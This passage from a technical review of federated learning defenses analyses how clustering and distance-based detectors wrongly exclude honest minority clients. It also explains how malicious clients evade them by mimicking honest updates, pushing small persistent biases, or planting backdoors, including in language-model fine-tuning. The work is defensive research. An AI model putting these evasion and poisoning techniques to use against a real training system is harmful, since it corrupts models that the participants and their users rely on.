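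In another test on Adult, Singh and colleagues added their detectors to an existing method for non-IID data in which all clients share a small dataset. Minority accuracy rose from 81.1% to 90.8% with declared attributes, 90.2% with the Gaussian mixture and 86.4% with DBSCAN.

### How far to trust the minority results

The study may understate the harm that the baseline distance rule does, because its minority was larger than a real one might be. Minority clients made up 38% of the clients on Adult, but Black people account for only 9.3% of the dataset's records. With a 38% minority, the third quartile fell among the minority clients' distances and raised the rule's limit. If each group's updates were identical, the rule would accept all the honest clients at that share. With a minority of 10%, both quartiles would fall within the majority and the rule would reject the whole minority.

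The accuracy figures are harder to believe. Nineteen clients with 1,500 records each need 28,500 records, but Adult contains only 4,228 records of Black people. The clients must have reused records, which Singh and colleagues don't explain. Reuse makes minority clients more alike and may put one client's test records in another's training data. This could explain why the federated models beat a model trained centrally on the same dataset, which reached 87.3% for Black people. Reuse can't explain all the gains, because the majority in Athletes had enough records to give each client different ones, and accuracy there still rose from 92.8% with central training to 99.8% in one federated setting.

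The best results with declared attributes came from *k* = 3, and in a group of three the distance rule can't reject anyone. If two clients send the same update and the third sends a different one, the third is always twice as far from the group's average as the others. With distances of 1, 1 and 2, the quartiles are 1 and 1.5 and the upper limit is 2.25, so the rule accepts the third client however extreme its update is. If all 20 clients with minority data on Adult declared the same attributes, the grouping algorithm would produce five groups of three and one of five, and the rule couldn't reject any of the 15 clients in the groups of three. At *k* = 5, where the rule can reject clients in every group, minority accuracy on Adult with two local steps was 92.6%, not far above the baseline. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to information lost in larger groups, but it would also be explained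 by the rule rejecting clients again.

The false positive counts therefore need to be compared with how often each detector caught the malicious client, which the study doesn't report. It cites the lower accuracy on the malicious client's data instead, but this is weak evidence. On Athletes, 75% of that client's labels were false, so a model unaffected by the attack would score about 25% on them, yet the reported accuracy was around 80%. If accuracy was instead measured against the true labels, it isn't clear why it should be lower than for honest clients with the same kind of data.

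Singh and colleagues also applied two fairness measures to the server's decisions about clients. One of them, equal opportunity, is the difference between the shares of honest minority and honest majority clients that the server rejects, so zero is best. With two local steps on Adult, the difference was 0.021 for the distance rule and 0.031 for declared attributes with *k* = 3. With five steps, it was 0.025 for the distance rule and 0.003 for declared attributes. If the 9.6% rejection rate for minority clients applies to the same settings, the distance rule must also have rejected roughly 7% to 12% of majority updates, which means it rejected many honest updates but was not strongly biased against the minority.

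Predictive equality compares the share of malicious clients that the server accepts in each group. On Adult, the only malicious client held minority data, so there was no majority rate to compare. Singh and colleagues still report values of this measure for Adult, but they don't say how they obtained them.

The scope is also limited to a single malicious client, one type of attack and small tables of records, not images or text. The method that depends on declared attributes has a further weakness because a malicious client can declare false ones. Two colluding clients in a group of three could even make the honest member look like the outlier.

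### Does exclusion feed itself?

Some detectors remove a flagged client permanently. Others test it again in every round, but if the server excludes an honest subgroup early, it may keep excluding it. The model learns little from the subgroup's data, so the subgroup's loss stays high and its updates stay large while those of the accepted clients shrink.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. 80% of the clients use only *a*, the other 20% use only *b*, and the best value is 1 in both cases. Each client's loss is half the squared error in the parameter it uses, and in each round the server subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from the model. At the start, the two groups' gradients are 1.41 apart.

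If the server accepts every client, the distance falls to 0.36 after 50 rounds, because the model learns both parameters. If the server excludes the smaller subgroup, *b* stays at 0 and the distance never falls below 1. With a density threshold of 0.5, the smaller subgroup would join the majority's cluster by round 35 if the server had accepted it until then, and would otherwise never join.

The effect depends on whether one model can serve both subgroups. Suppose instead that the model has a single parameter *w*, whose best value is 0 for most clients and 1 for the rest. Their gradients are *w* and *w* − 1, which are always 1 apart, so excluding one subgroup doesn't change the distance between them. The loop could also fail to start if the subgroups' data are similar enough that a model trained only on the accepted clients also works for the excluded ones.

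It is not yet known whether this happens in practice. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues. With FUSE on CIFAR-10, the highest-loss fifth of clients kept 99.8% of their weight in the first 300 rounds and 95.2% over the whole training run. The share also fell on MNIST, from 98.5% to 94.3%, and slightly on the handwritten characters, but it rose on AGNews, from 90.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues say the share fell because honest clients' losses are still similar early in training. That would produce the same pattern even if earlier rejections had no effect on later ones.

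A direct test would exclude one honest subgroup for a fixed number of rounds, readmit it, and compare its later distance from the other clients with its distance in an otherwise identical run without the exclusion. None of these studies did this. Varying the length of the exclusion would also be useful, since a subgroup might recover from ten lost rounds but not from a hundred.

Exclusion may also sustain itself by driving away the people who run the clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that wrongly flagged participants can lose reputation, payments and access to later projects, and may stop taking part. If a hospital leaves, the model can no longer learn from that hospital's patients, and the remaining clients look more uniform than the population the model is meant to serve.

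## How can malicious clients pass as an honest subgroup?

If a detector excludes honest clients, its operator can loosen it, for example by widening the radius within which updates count as neighbors. But the detector uses only the updates, so it accepts a malicious update anywhere it would accept an honest one. Loosening it to admit more honest clients therefore also makes it easier for malicious clients to be accepted.

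### The accepted region

A detector's accepted region is the set of updates it would accept. In the simplest case, this is every update within a distance *r* of the honest average. To avoid false positives, *r* must be at least the distance from that average to the farthest honest update. If a share $\beta$ of the accepted clients is malicious, they can move the average by at most $\beta r$, so they can do more harm undetected when honest clients differ more.

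Consider only the gradient of the four output biases in the earlier four-class example, with an untrained model and an honest average of zero. With IID data and 1,000 images per client, sampling noise gives this gradient a typical length of 0.027, so a radius of 0.1 accepts practically every honest client. If some honest clients hold a single class, the radius must be 0.87 to include them. The malicious client that relabels class 1 as class 2 sends a gradient of exactly that length, so only the wider radius accepts it. With 20% malicious clients, widening the radius raises the largest possible shift in the average from 0.02 to 0.17.

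A density-based detector has a less regular region, which covers everything close enough to an accepted cluster. It extends wherever honest clients scatter.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) gives an example of honest and malicious updates overlapping. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained a model on CIFAR-10, split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The malicious clients used sign flipping, a crude attack. Even so, in the round the paper examines, one honest update was closer to a malicious update than to another honest update.

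### Ordinary malicious updates and extreme honest ones

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how conspicuous a malicious client is under strong label skew. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and sampled ten clients per round. One of the 100 planted a backdoor triggered by a small pixel pattern. They calculated the average length of each client's updates over the training run.

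The malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. Its dataset was ordinary in size and class balance, while some honest clients had large, very unbalanced datasets. Detectors wrongly flagged honest clients more often when their updates were long and varied a lot in length.

This result comes from one malicious client in one division of the data, so the client's rank partly reflects the data it happened to receive. Dirichlet sampling also produces quantity skew, which may explain some of the long honest updates. Li, Gu and colleagues also plotted the clients' final-layer weights in two dimensions, and the malicious models lay in the middle of the range. This plot is weaker evidence because the two dimensions may leave out whatever distinguishes a backdoor. Li, Gu and colleagues make the same criticism of Rflbat, a detector that compares models in a similar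 two-dimensional projection.

The detection tests give stronger evidence. They used three image datasets and one malicious client that attacked for 200 rounds. The table shows how often FLAME rejected malicious and honest clients.

| Dataset | Dirichlet parameter | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 99.0% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 62.0% | 37.5% |
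| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 97.0% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 5.0% | 32.8% |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 9.0% | 32.1% |

Assuming the malicious client took part in every attacked round, FLAME rejected about four of the ten clients per round on CIFAR-10 and about three on the other datasets, regardless of skew. It can reject at most four, because its accepted cluster must contain at least six. Rejecting three clients at random would catch the malicious one 30% of the time. Under strong skew on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, FLAME caught it much less often than that, and an honest client was several times as likely to be rejected as the malicious one. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, had almost the same results on these two datasets.

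### When the malicious group is the tighter one

Malicious clients with a shared goal may send very similar updates, so they look more like a cluster than a scattered honest minority does. Suppose a server runs DBSCAN with a minimum count of four and accepts every cluster. Five malicious updates lie within 0.1 of one another, while five updates from an honest minority lie 0.6 apart. With a radius of 0.5, DBSCAN clusters the malicious updates and labels the honest minority's updates as noise. Admitting the honest minority requires a radius of at least 0.6, which also admits the malicious clients.

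Some detectors therefore treat close similarity as a warning sign. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) reduces each client's final-layer update to two numbers, splits the clients into two clusters with k-means and suspects the cluster whose members are more alike. However, an honest subgroup with nearly identical data can easily be that cluster. SRFed, described earlier, instead drops the loosest cluster.

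STAR-FL also checks whether each client's update resembles its own earlier ones. This could protect a tight honest subgroup whose behavior is consistent, but the paper's text and algorithm combine the two checks differently. In the text, the server removes clients that fail both checks. In the algorithm, it keeps only clients that pass both, so a tight honest subgroup would be removed just because its members' updates resemble one another.

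Tabassum and Wu ran their main tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with IID data. With 30% malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate on Fashion-MNIST was 3.6% with IID data, 9.1% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and 20.1% with a parameter of 0.5. They explain that malicious updates also become more diverse when data is skewed, which would undermine a test based on similarity. The comparison is confounded because they also let the number of clusters vary in the non-IID runs and left out an outlier check. With 10% malicious clients, the success rate stayed between 2.1% and 2.5% in all three settings.

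FoolsGold, an older method, also treats similar updates as suspicious. Li, Gu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with malicious clients making up 30% to 70% of the total. When the malicious clients shared a goal, FoolsGold caught all of them but also rejected 13% to 34% of honest updates. When they pursued separate goals, it caught only 23% to 38% of them and rejected about half or more of the honest updates.

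### Repeating an honest client's update

Karimireddy and colleagues studied a limiting case in which the malicious clients copy an honest client's update. Because that update comes from training on real data, no test of that round's updates can tell which sender is honest. The copies do harm because the server counts one client's data several times.

They used 20 honest and five malicious clients. For the non-IID runs, they divided MNIST by digit as in their attack-free test, but made the digits equally common, so about two clients held each digit. The table gives average accuracy over three runs of 600 training steps. For the last column, they added bucketing, averaging the updates in random pairs.

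| Rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.20% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centered clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Krum is especially vulnerable because it selects an update with close neighbors. Each of the six identical updates has five neighbors at distance zero. If all other distances were equal, Krum would add up 13 nonzero distances for a copied update and 18 for any other, so it would always select a copied one. This does little harm with IID data, because every client holds all ten digits, but with non-IID data the model learns mainly from a client that holds only one or two.

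Averaging survives because copies change it only in proportion to their number. Suppose 20 honest clients send +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and five malicious clients copy one that sends +1. The average moves from 0 to 0.2, but the median jumps to 1. In general, the average becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\bar\Delta_H + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{copied}}$$

where $\bar\Delta_H$ is the average honest update and $\beta$ is the malicious share. This amounts to training on the honest data with extra weight for one client. In the MNIST experiment, the copied client's digit would get about 28% of the total weight instead of 10%, and every other digit would still get about 8%. One model can learn all ten digits, so this imbalance hardly matters.

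The same rule does not protect against an update of arbitrary length. In one test by Ergisi and colleagues, three of ten clients sent very long updates that pointed against the honest average. With both IID and non-IID data, plain averaging fell to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

A largest-cluster rule would probably fail the repeated-update test. The copied client, its five copies and the other client with the same digit would form a cluster of seven, while every other digit would have a cluster of about two. The server would then accept the seven and discard 18 honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues didn't test a clustering detector, so this is a prediction.

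The conclusion that the server can't filter out the copies is too strong. Two honest clients practically never send identical lists of a million numbers, so a server that receives six identical updates could keep just one. It wouldn't know which client was honest, but it would remove the extra weight. This doesn't work for updates that are only similar, because honest clients with the same kind of data also send similar updates. Counting each group of similar updates once would give a large honest subgroup the weight of a single client. The experiment also assumes that malicious clients can see an honest update before they send their own, which an ordinary federated client can't do.

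### Does staying inside the honest spread limit the damage?

In a single round, malicious clients that must look honest can move the average by at most $\beta r$. This limit is useful when honest clients are similar. It also tightens during training if one model can fit everyone's data, because honest gradients then all shrink, and a malicious client must shrink its updates too or stand out.

Ergisi and colleagues tested weak and strong versions of an attack that pushes against the honest average. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients, mixing similar updates before taking the coordinate-wise median.

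| Data | No attack | Strong push | Weak push |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 78.54% | 77.52% | 72.25% |
| Non-IID | 60.02% | 57.05% | 23.40% |

The strong push did little harm because the defense largely suppressed it. The weak push did more harm, with a loss of about six percentage points on IID data and 37 on non-IID data. Attackers therefore have to weaken their push to stay hidden, but by much less when honest clients differ. Theoretical limits may not help much either. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues found that $G^2$, the bound on how much honest gradients differ, can be so large in practice that an error guarantee based on it is almost meaningless.

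#### Small biases that persist

A small shift in one round can still matter if it is repeated. Suppose the honest clients' average loss is bowl-shaped with curvature $\mu$, and malicious clients keep pushing in the same direction from a distance *r*. As the model moves away from its best point, the honest gradients pull it back more strongly. The two forces balance at a distance of

$$\frac{\beta r}{\mu}$$

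from the best model. With 20% malicious clients and *r* = 1, the distance is 0.2 if the curvature is 1, but 20 if the curvature is 0.01. The reply therefore holds only for changes that the honest clients' data strongly oppose.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), also by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, proves that methods ignoring past rounds can diverge when malicious clients coordinate small biases over time. It proposes momentum as a remedy. If each client sends a running average that gives 90% of the weight to the past, independent noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size, but a constant bias keeps its full size, so it becomes easier to detect.

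But with non-IID data, momentum doesn't remove the differences between honest clients, so a persistent malicious bias can still look like the effect of an honest client's unusual data. Ergisi and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under "a little is enough", an attack that keeps malicious updates within the normal variation of honest ones.

| Rule | IID, no momentum | IID, momentum | Non-IID, no momentum | Non-IID, momentum |
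|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 50.76% | 78.61% | 14.48% | 23.59% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 57.80% | 80.57% | 11.69% | 15.89% |
| Geometric median | 57.45% | 80.75% | 20.97% | 12.07% |
| PRODIGY | 85.04% | 84.44% | 66.14% | 57.16% |

Momentum raised the accuracy of the first three rules by more than 20 points with IID data, but left it close to random guessing with non-IID data. PRODIGY did better because it gives less weight to clients whose nearest neighbors are very similar, but this can also reduce the weight of honest clients in a tight subgroup. With momentum, non-IID data and no attack, PRODIGY reached 66.15%, compared with 69.88% for plain averaging. Ergisi and colleagues give no margin of error for these runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

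#### Backdoors

Backdoors weaken the reply further because honest data contain few or no inputs with the attacker's trigger. Honest clients' gradients therefore hardly oppose the change, which corresponds to near-zero curvature in the formula above. A small push can succeed without noticeably reducing ordinary accuracy. *CARVY-FL* (2026) gives this as a reason for treating backdoors as the main threat.

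A limit on an update's total distance from the average also does little to restrict changes to individual parameters. Suppose honest updates have a million parameters and each differs from the average by about 0.001, which gives a total distance of 1. An update that differs by 0.1 in only 100 parameters has the same total distance, but it changes those parameters by 100 times the normal variation. *FedLNS* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where honest variation across millions or billions of parameters can hide a malicious change.

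In CIFAR-10 tests by Li, Gu and colleagues, making the client data more skewed (lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.9 to 0.3) raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.9% to 88.5% despite FLAME's clipping and noise. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 92.1% to 91.8%.

Less conspicuous attacks could succeed without strong skew. At the milder setting of 0.9, Li, Gu and colleagues tried four attacks designed to avoid detection. On CIFAR-10, FLAME rejected only 10% to 30.5% of the malicious updates, and the backdoors succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, with ordinary accuracy still above 91%. On EMNIST, however, FLAME caught one of the four attacks 98% of the time.

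The error bounds discussed earlier concern the average loss on honest clients' data, so they don't rule out such attacks. If the trigger appears in one in 10,000 ordinary inputs, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their analysis and describe them as an open problem when data are non-IID.

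## Can the number of clusters or the density threshold be read off the data?

A clustering detector has to find the groups among the updates and then decide which groups are honest. A server can count clumps in the updates and measure how tightly packed they are, which can help it find the groups. The updates are much less helpful for deciding which groups are honest, because an honest subgroup and a malicious group can produce the same clump.

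### Fixing the number in advance

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues use the pigeonhole principle to argue against fixing the number of clusters. Suppose a detector always forms *k* clusters and an attacker plants *k* different backdoors, each through its own set of clients. Together with the honest clients, these sets make *k* + 1 groups, so at least two groups must share a cluster, and one of them may be the honest group.

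The argument shows only that a mixed cluster is possible. With *k* = 2 and two backdoors, the malicious groups could share one cluster and leave the honest clients alone in the other. In FLAME's illustration of the problem, however, one malicious group plants a backdoor, another sends random models, and k-means puts both groups in the same cluster as honest clients.

A detector needs at least *m* + *b* clusters to separate *m* honest subgroups and *b* malicious groups from one another. With four honest subgroups, one malicious group and *k* = 4, at least two of the five groups must share a cluster.

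Which groups end up together depends on their sizes as well as their distances. k-means tries to minimize the sum of squared distances from the updates to their cluster centers. Merging two tight groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, whose centers are a distance *d* apart, raises this sum by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2$$

If the three groups in the earlier example (honest subgroups of 45 and 35 clients and a malicious group of 20) are equally far apart, the merger that increases the clustering objective least at *k* = 2 joins the 20 malicious clients to the 35 honest ones. The mixed cluster has 55 members, so both a majority rule and a largest-cluster rule accept it and discard the other 45 honest clients.

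Setting *k* too high is also risky. Suppose 75 honest clients form one cloud and 25 malicious clients form another. If *k* is 5, k-means may split the honest cloud into four clusters of about 19 each, which would make the malicious cluster the largest.

### Estimating the number of groups

Statisticians have several ways to estimate *k*. The gap statistic, which FLDetector uses, compares the data with evenly spread data. For each *k*, the server clusters the data and computes $W_k$, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centers. This sum shrinks as *k* grows even if there are no real groups, so the server does the same with random points spread evenly over the same range:

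$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln W_k^{\text{random}}\big] - \ln W_k$$

The gap statistic picks the smallest *k* whose gap is at least the gap for *k* + 1 minus an allowance for sampling error. Suppose there are many clients, all honest, and half have suspicion scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, while the other half have scores between 0.9 and 1. The gap is −0.89 for one cluster, 3.22 for two and 2.88 for three. The statistic correctly finds two groups, and FLDetector then removes the half with the higher scores.

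The server can also choose *k* with the silhouette score. For client *i*, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the server picks the *k* with the highest average. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Nine clients each send a single number. Three honest clients send 0, 1 and 2, three honest clients with more varied data send 10, 14 and 18, and three malicious clients send 5, 5.2 and 5.4. With *k* = 2, k-means puts the malicious clients together with the honest ones at 0, 1 and 2, for an average score of 0.64. No larger *k* scores above 0.59. Even the true division into three groups would score only 0.63, so the silhouette score prefers the mixed cluster.

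The silhouette score is defined only for two or more clusters, so it can't directly test whether all clients belong together. In *FedGT* (2023), the server assumes a single cluster if the score falls below a threshold. Otherwise it chooses *k* with the Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest cluster diameter. The threshold is one more setting to choose. A low score can also mean that the clients form a diffuse cloud, in which case no value of *k* is correct.

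The Bayesian information criterion is for statistical models such as a mixture of Gaussians, and the mixture detector for minority clients described earlier used it. It rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln \hat L$$

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of clients and $\hat L$ the probability density the fitted model gives to the data. The server chooses the model with the lowest value. If each client has a single score, a second Gaussian adds three parameters, so it must raise $\ln \hat L$ by more than $1.5\ln n$ to be chosen. If it raises $\ln \hat L$ by 0.05 per client, the gain with 100 clients is 5, less than the required 6.9, and the server chooses one group. With 200 clients, the gain is 10, more than the required 7.9, and the server chooses two. The clients differ by the same amount in both cases, but the server has more evidence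 of the difference when there are more clients, and that difference may be between honest subgroups.

Spectral clustering estimates the number of clusters from a matrix *W* of similarities between clients. The server computes *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of each client's total similarity to the others. If the clusters have no similarity to each other, the number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of clusters. With real data, one can count the eigenvalues close to zero. *FLAegis* (2025) adopts spectral clustering because a server doesn't know how many clients are malicious. But the server can't learn that from the number of clusters. Five clusters give five zero eigenvalues whether all five are honest or one is malicious.

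None of these calculations uses information about which clients are honest. If three honest clinics with the same scanner had sent 5, 5.2 and 5.4, every value in the nine-client example would be the same.

### Naming the malicious group

A common way to identify the malicious group is to pick the one farthest from the typical client. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) applies this rule to clients that pretend to train so that they can receive the shared model. Its method chooses between one cluster and two, and if there are two, it flags the one farther from the median scores as suspect, assuming that free-riders are fewer than half of the clients. This assumption keeps the median close to honest behavior, but the farther cluster could still be a minority of honest clients.

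Other rules use a cluster's spread or the size of a score. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) divides clients into two clusters and tests a rule that excludes the one with the larger average radius. The rule was unstable and failed to identify compromised clients on some tasks. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) estimates how many clients are malicious by fitting two Gaussians to the clients' scores. The fit determines where to divide the scores, but the method assumes that the higher-scoring group is malicious.

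Better clustering doesn't necessarily help identify which cluster is poisoned. *ProtegoFed* (2026) clusters training examples instead of clients, and uses the silhouette score to choose between hierarchical clustering and HDBSCAN because neither was best on its own. When more than half of a client's examples were poisoned, the main cluster in the initial local clustering was still the poisoned one.

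*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* separates grouping clients from deciding which groups are malicious. It clusters clients by two influence scores and marks clusters with a positive average on one score as potentially malicious. Some honest clients also have high values on that score, so it uses the difference between the two scores to distinguish them from malicious clients. The grouping can depend on the distance measure, and in the paper's example, malicious clients form their own clusters under a scaled Euclidean distance but mix with honest clients under the ordinary one.

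### One radius for unequal groups

DBSCAN needs a radius instead of *k*. The table shows how DBSCAN clusters the nine clients when a dense neighborhood requires three points, including the one at its center.

| Radius | Honest at 0, 1, 2 | Malicious at 5, 5.2, 5.4 | Honest at 10, 14, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to just under 1 | Noise | Own cluster | Noise |
| 1 to just under 3 | Own cluster | Own cluster | Noise |
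| 3 to just under 4 | Merged with malicious | Merged with first honest group | Noise |
| 4 to just under 4.6 | Merged with malicious | Merged with first honest group | Own cluster |
| 4.6 or more | One cluster of all nine | One cluster of all nine | One cluster of all nine |

The honest clients at 10, 14 and 18 form a cluster only at a radius of 4 or more. But at any radius of 3 or more, the malicious client at 5 is within reach of the honest client at 2, so their groups merge. No radius therefore clusters both honest groups while keeping the malicious group separate. The smallest radius that produces any cluster produces one containing only malicious clients.

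A server can search for a radius automatically, as Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues do in a version of FLAME that hides the clients' models from the server. This version replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN and finds the radius by binary search. On CIFAR-10 it filtered out every malicious model, while the standard version let a few through. But a search needs a target, and for a detector that requires a majority cluster, the natural target is the smallest radius that produces one. With the nine clients, that radius is 3, and the resulting cluster contains three honest and three malicious clients.

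HDBSCAN can separate all three groups because it doesn't apply the same radius everywhere. It does so with a minimum cluster size of three and density estimated from each client's nearest neighbor. If it uses the two nearest neighbors instead, the clients at 10, 14 and 18 become noise again. Even when it finds all three clusters, each contains three clients, so size doesn't distinguish the malicious one. The malicious cluster is the tightest here, but with different data an honest one could be.

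### What the minimum cluster size decides

If a server accepts every cluster and rejects noise, the minimum cluster size sets the smallest honest subgroup that may contribute to the model. With a minimum of ten, nine clinics that share a rare type of patient count as noise, however similar their updates are. Choosing the minimum is therefore a policy decision, because measuring the updates cannot determine whether nine clinics are too few to matter.

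An attacker can also use the same number to decide how many clients to control. With a minimum of three, any three malicious clients that send similar updates can form their own cluster. Raising the minimum to ten makes this harder, but it also excludes the nine clinics. If six collaborating hospitals each treat a different kind of patient, every honest subgroup has one member, so even a minimum of two excludes them all.

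FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to *n*/2 + 1, so only a majority of clients can form a cluster. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same setting to defend federated fine-tuning of language models. They justify it by assuming an honest majority, so the number comes from the threat model, not from the data.

A fixed minimum number of updates can represent different shares of the clients in different systems. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires five updates for a dense neighborhood in all its experiments, which is a quarter of the 20 clients in its image tests but a tenth of the 50 clients in its news-recommendation test.

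Sampling also makes it partly a matter of chance whether an honest subgroup reaches the minimum cluster size. Suppose the subgroup makes up 10% of a large population and the minimum is three. If the server samples 20 clients per round, at least three come from the subgroup in only 32% of rounds, compared with 89% if it samples 50. The server could set the minimum as a percentage of the sample, but choosing that percentage would be the same policy decision.

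### Settings that don't stay right

#### Training round

The suitable radius changes during training. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates get shorter in later rounds. If all distances shrink to a tenth of their initial size, two groups that start 2 apart end up 0.2 apart, so a radius of 0.5 separates them at first but merges them later. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that using a single radius for all rounds is infeasible.

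Cosine distance removes the effect of length, but a fixed threshold can fail in the opposite direction, because the angle between honest subgroups' updates can widen during training. Chen and colleagues treat two clients as similar if the cosine between their updates is above 0.8. In the earlier model of updates with a common and an individual part, the cosine falls to 0.8 when the common part shrinks to three times the length of the individual part. If the common part shrinks further, the server stops treating the subgroups as similar, even though their data haven't changed.

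#### Model layer

A threshold that suits one layer may not suit another, partly because layers differ in size. If two updates differ by about 0.001 in every parameter, their Euclidean distance is 0.1 in a layer with 10,000 parameters and 1 in a layer with a million, so a radius of 0.5 would group them in the smaller layer and separate them in the larger one. Feature skew can also affect some parameters more than others. In the earlier logistic regression example, honest clients with feature skew had identical bias gradients but perpendicular weight gradients, so a threshold tuned on the biases would be far too tight for the weights.

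#### Number of clients

Each client tends to be closer to its nearest neighbor when the server samples more clients. Ten clients spread evenly along a line of length 1 are about 0.1 apart, and 100 are about 0.01 apart. A radius suited to ten clients would connect distant clients through long chains of neighbors when there are 100.

Thresholds on scores can also depend on the number of clients. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* adopts a margin of 0.05 from an older defense tested with ten clients. The score is normalized over all clients, so the paper scales the margin inversely with their number, to 0.005 for 100 clients. This scaling accounts for the number of clients but not for how much the honest ones differ from each other.

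### What published sensitivity tests show

Chen and colleagues tested several settings of FedGraph. The server links clients whose updates are similar, computes three measures of each client's position in the resulting network, and clusters the clients on these measures with HDBSCAN. The tests used ten clients, usually four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The table gives averages over five backdoor attacks for different numbers of neighbors in the density estimate.

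| Neighbors | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates flagged | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.67% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.34% | 6.77% |

The averages change gradually, but one attack went from never succeeding with two neighbors to succeeding 25.8% of the time with four. The evidence is also limited. The percentages are consistent with counts from ten rounds, so each detection rate for a single attack would be based on about 40 decisions, and one mistake would change it by 2.5 percentage points.

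The similarity threshold made a larger difference. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 increased detection from 85% to 96% and reduced false positives from 8.3% to 2%. Chen and colleagues explain that a strict threshold leaves mainly the malicious clients linked, because their updates are more alike.

In one reported round, each of the four malicious clients had links to the other three, and the six honest clients had no links. The honest clients formed the majority cluster because they were equally isolated. Four honest hospitals with nearly identical data could have the same links as the malicious clients, and the server would then exclude them.

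The number of attackers mattered even more than these settings. With one malicious client instead of four, FedGraph detected it only 32% of the time on average and flagged 11.6% of honest updates, or about one honest client per round. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attacker did little damage even without a defense, but that makes the result worse for honest clients, who were excluded more often when there was less to defend against.

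Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the radius in EnCAgg, which they derive from the distances between a few clients already known to be honest. A coefficient sets which of these distances the server uses, from the shortest at 0 to the longest at 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was stable for coefficients from 0.1 to 0.3. Larger coefficients lowered accuracy under stealthy attacks, especially when 60% of clients were malicious. The tests measured only the shared model's accuracy, not how many honest clients the server excluded.

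### Why simulated attacks are a poor guide

Choosing a setting by its detection and false positive rates requires knowing which clients are malicious. The experimenter knows this in a simulation, but a real server doesn't. Chen and colleagues assume a server that knows neither the number of malicious clients nor their targets, yet they chose the similarity threshold of 0.8 by comparing detection and false positive rates in experiments where both were known. The threshold therefore depends on information that the server could not have obtained in deployment.

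The simulated attacks may also be too easy. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar et al., 2025) surveyed 50 defense papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which is inherently robust to attacks, and 40% used simplistic attacks. If a loose threshold stops a crude attack on MNIST, an operator learns little about how that threshold would perform against a careful attacker on harder data.

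A real attacker can also react to the chosen setting. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) raises this problem for training settings, such as those clients use for local training. An earlier tuning tool looked for settings that made poisoning difficult for a simple attacker who used the same settings as honest clients, but malicious clients in federated learning can choose their own in response. The same reasoning applies to a density threshold, since an attacker who knows or can guess the radius can keep its updates just inside it.

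A simulation with a realistic attack can still give the wrong threshold if its honest clients are unrealistic. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) scores clients by how badly a separate model reconstructs their networks' activations. If client data were IID, the server could infer a reference threshold from the errors in a sample training run, but it can't do this with non-IID data because real clients' errors may be quite different. The paper instead uses a tolerance that is a fixed fraction of the range of errors in each round.

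Setting the tolerance to a fraction of the range of errors adapts it to their scale, but an attacker can influence that range. Suppose the fraction is 0.2 and honest errors lie between 1 and 2, so the tolerance is 0.2. One malicious client with an error of 11 raises the tolerance to 2, which could help other malicious clients with smaller errors get accepted. Someone must also still choose the fraction before seeing the clients' data.

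Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues recommend filtering backdoors more conservatively when data are non-IID, and warn that filters need tuning in this setting. They add that under stronger skew the server may need a trusted signal, such as validation on a proxy dataset. Such a signal gives the server some evidence about which groups are honest, which a better estimate of *k* or the radius does not.

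## What do experiments under label skew and feature skew show?

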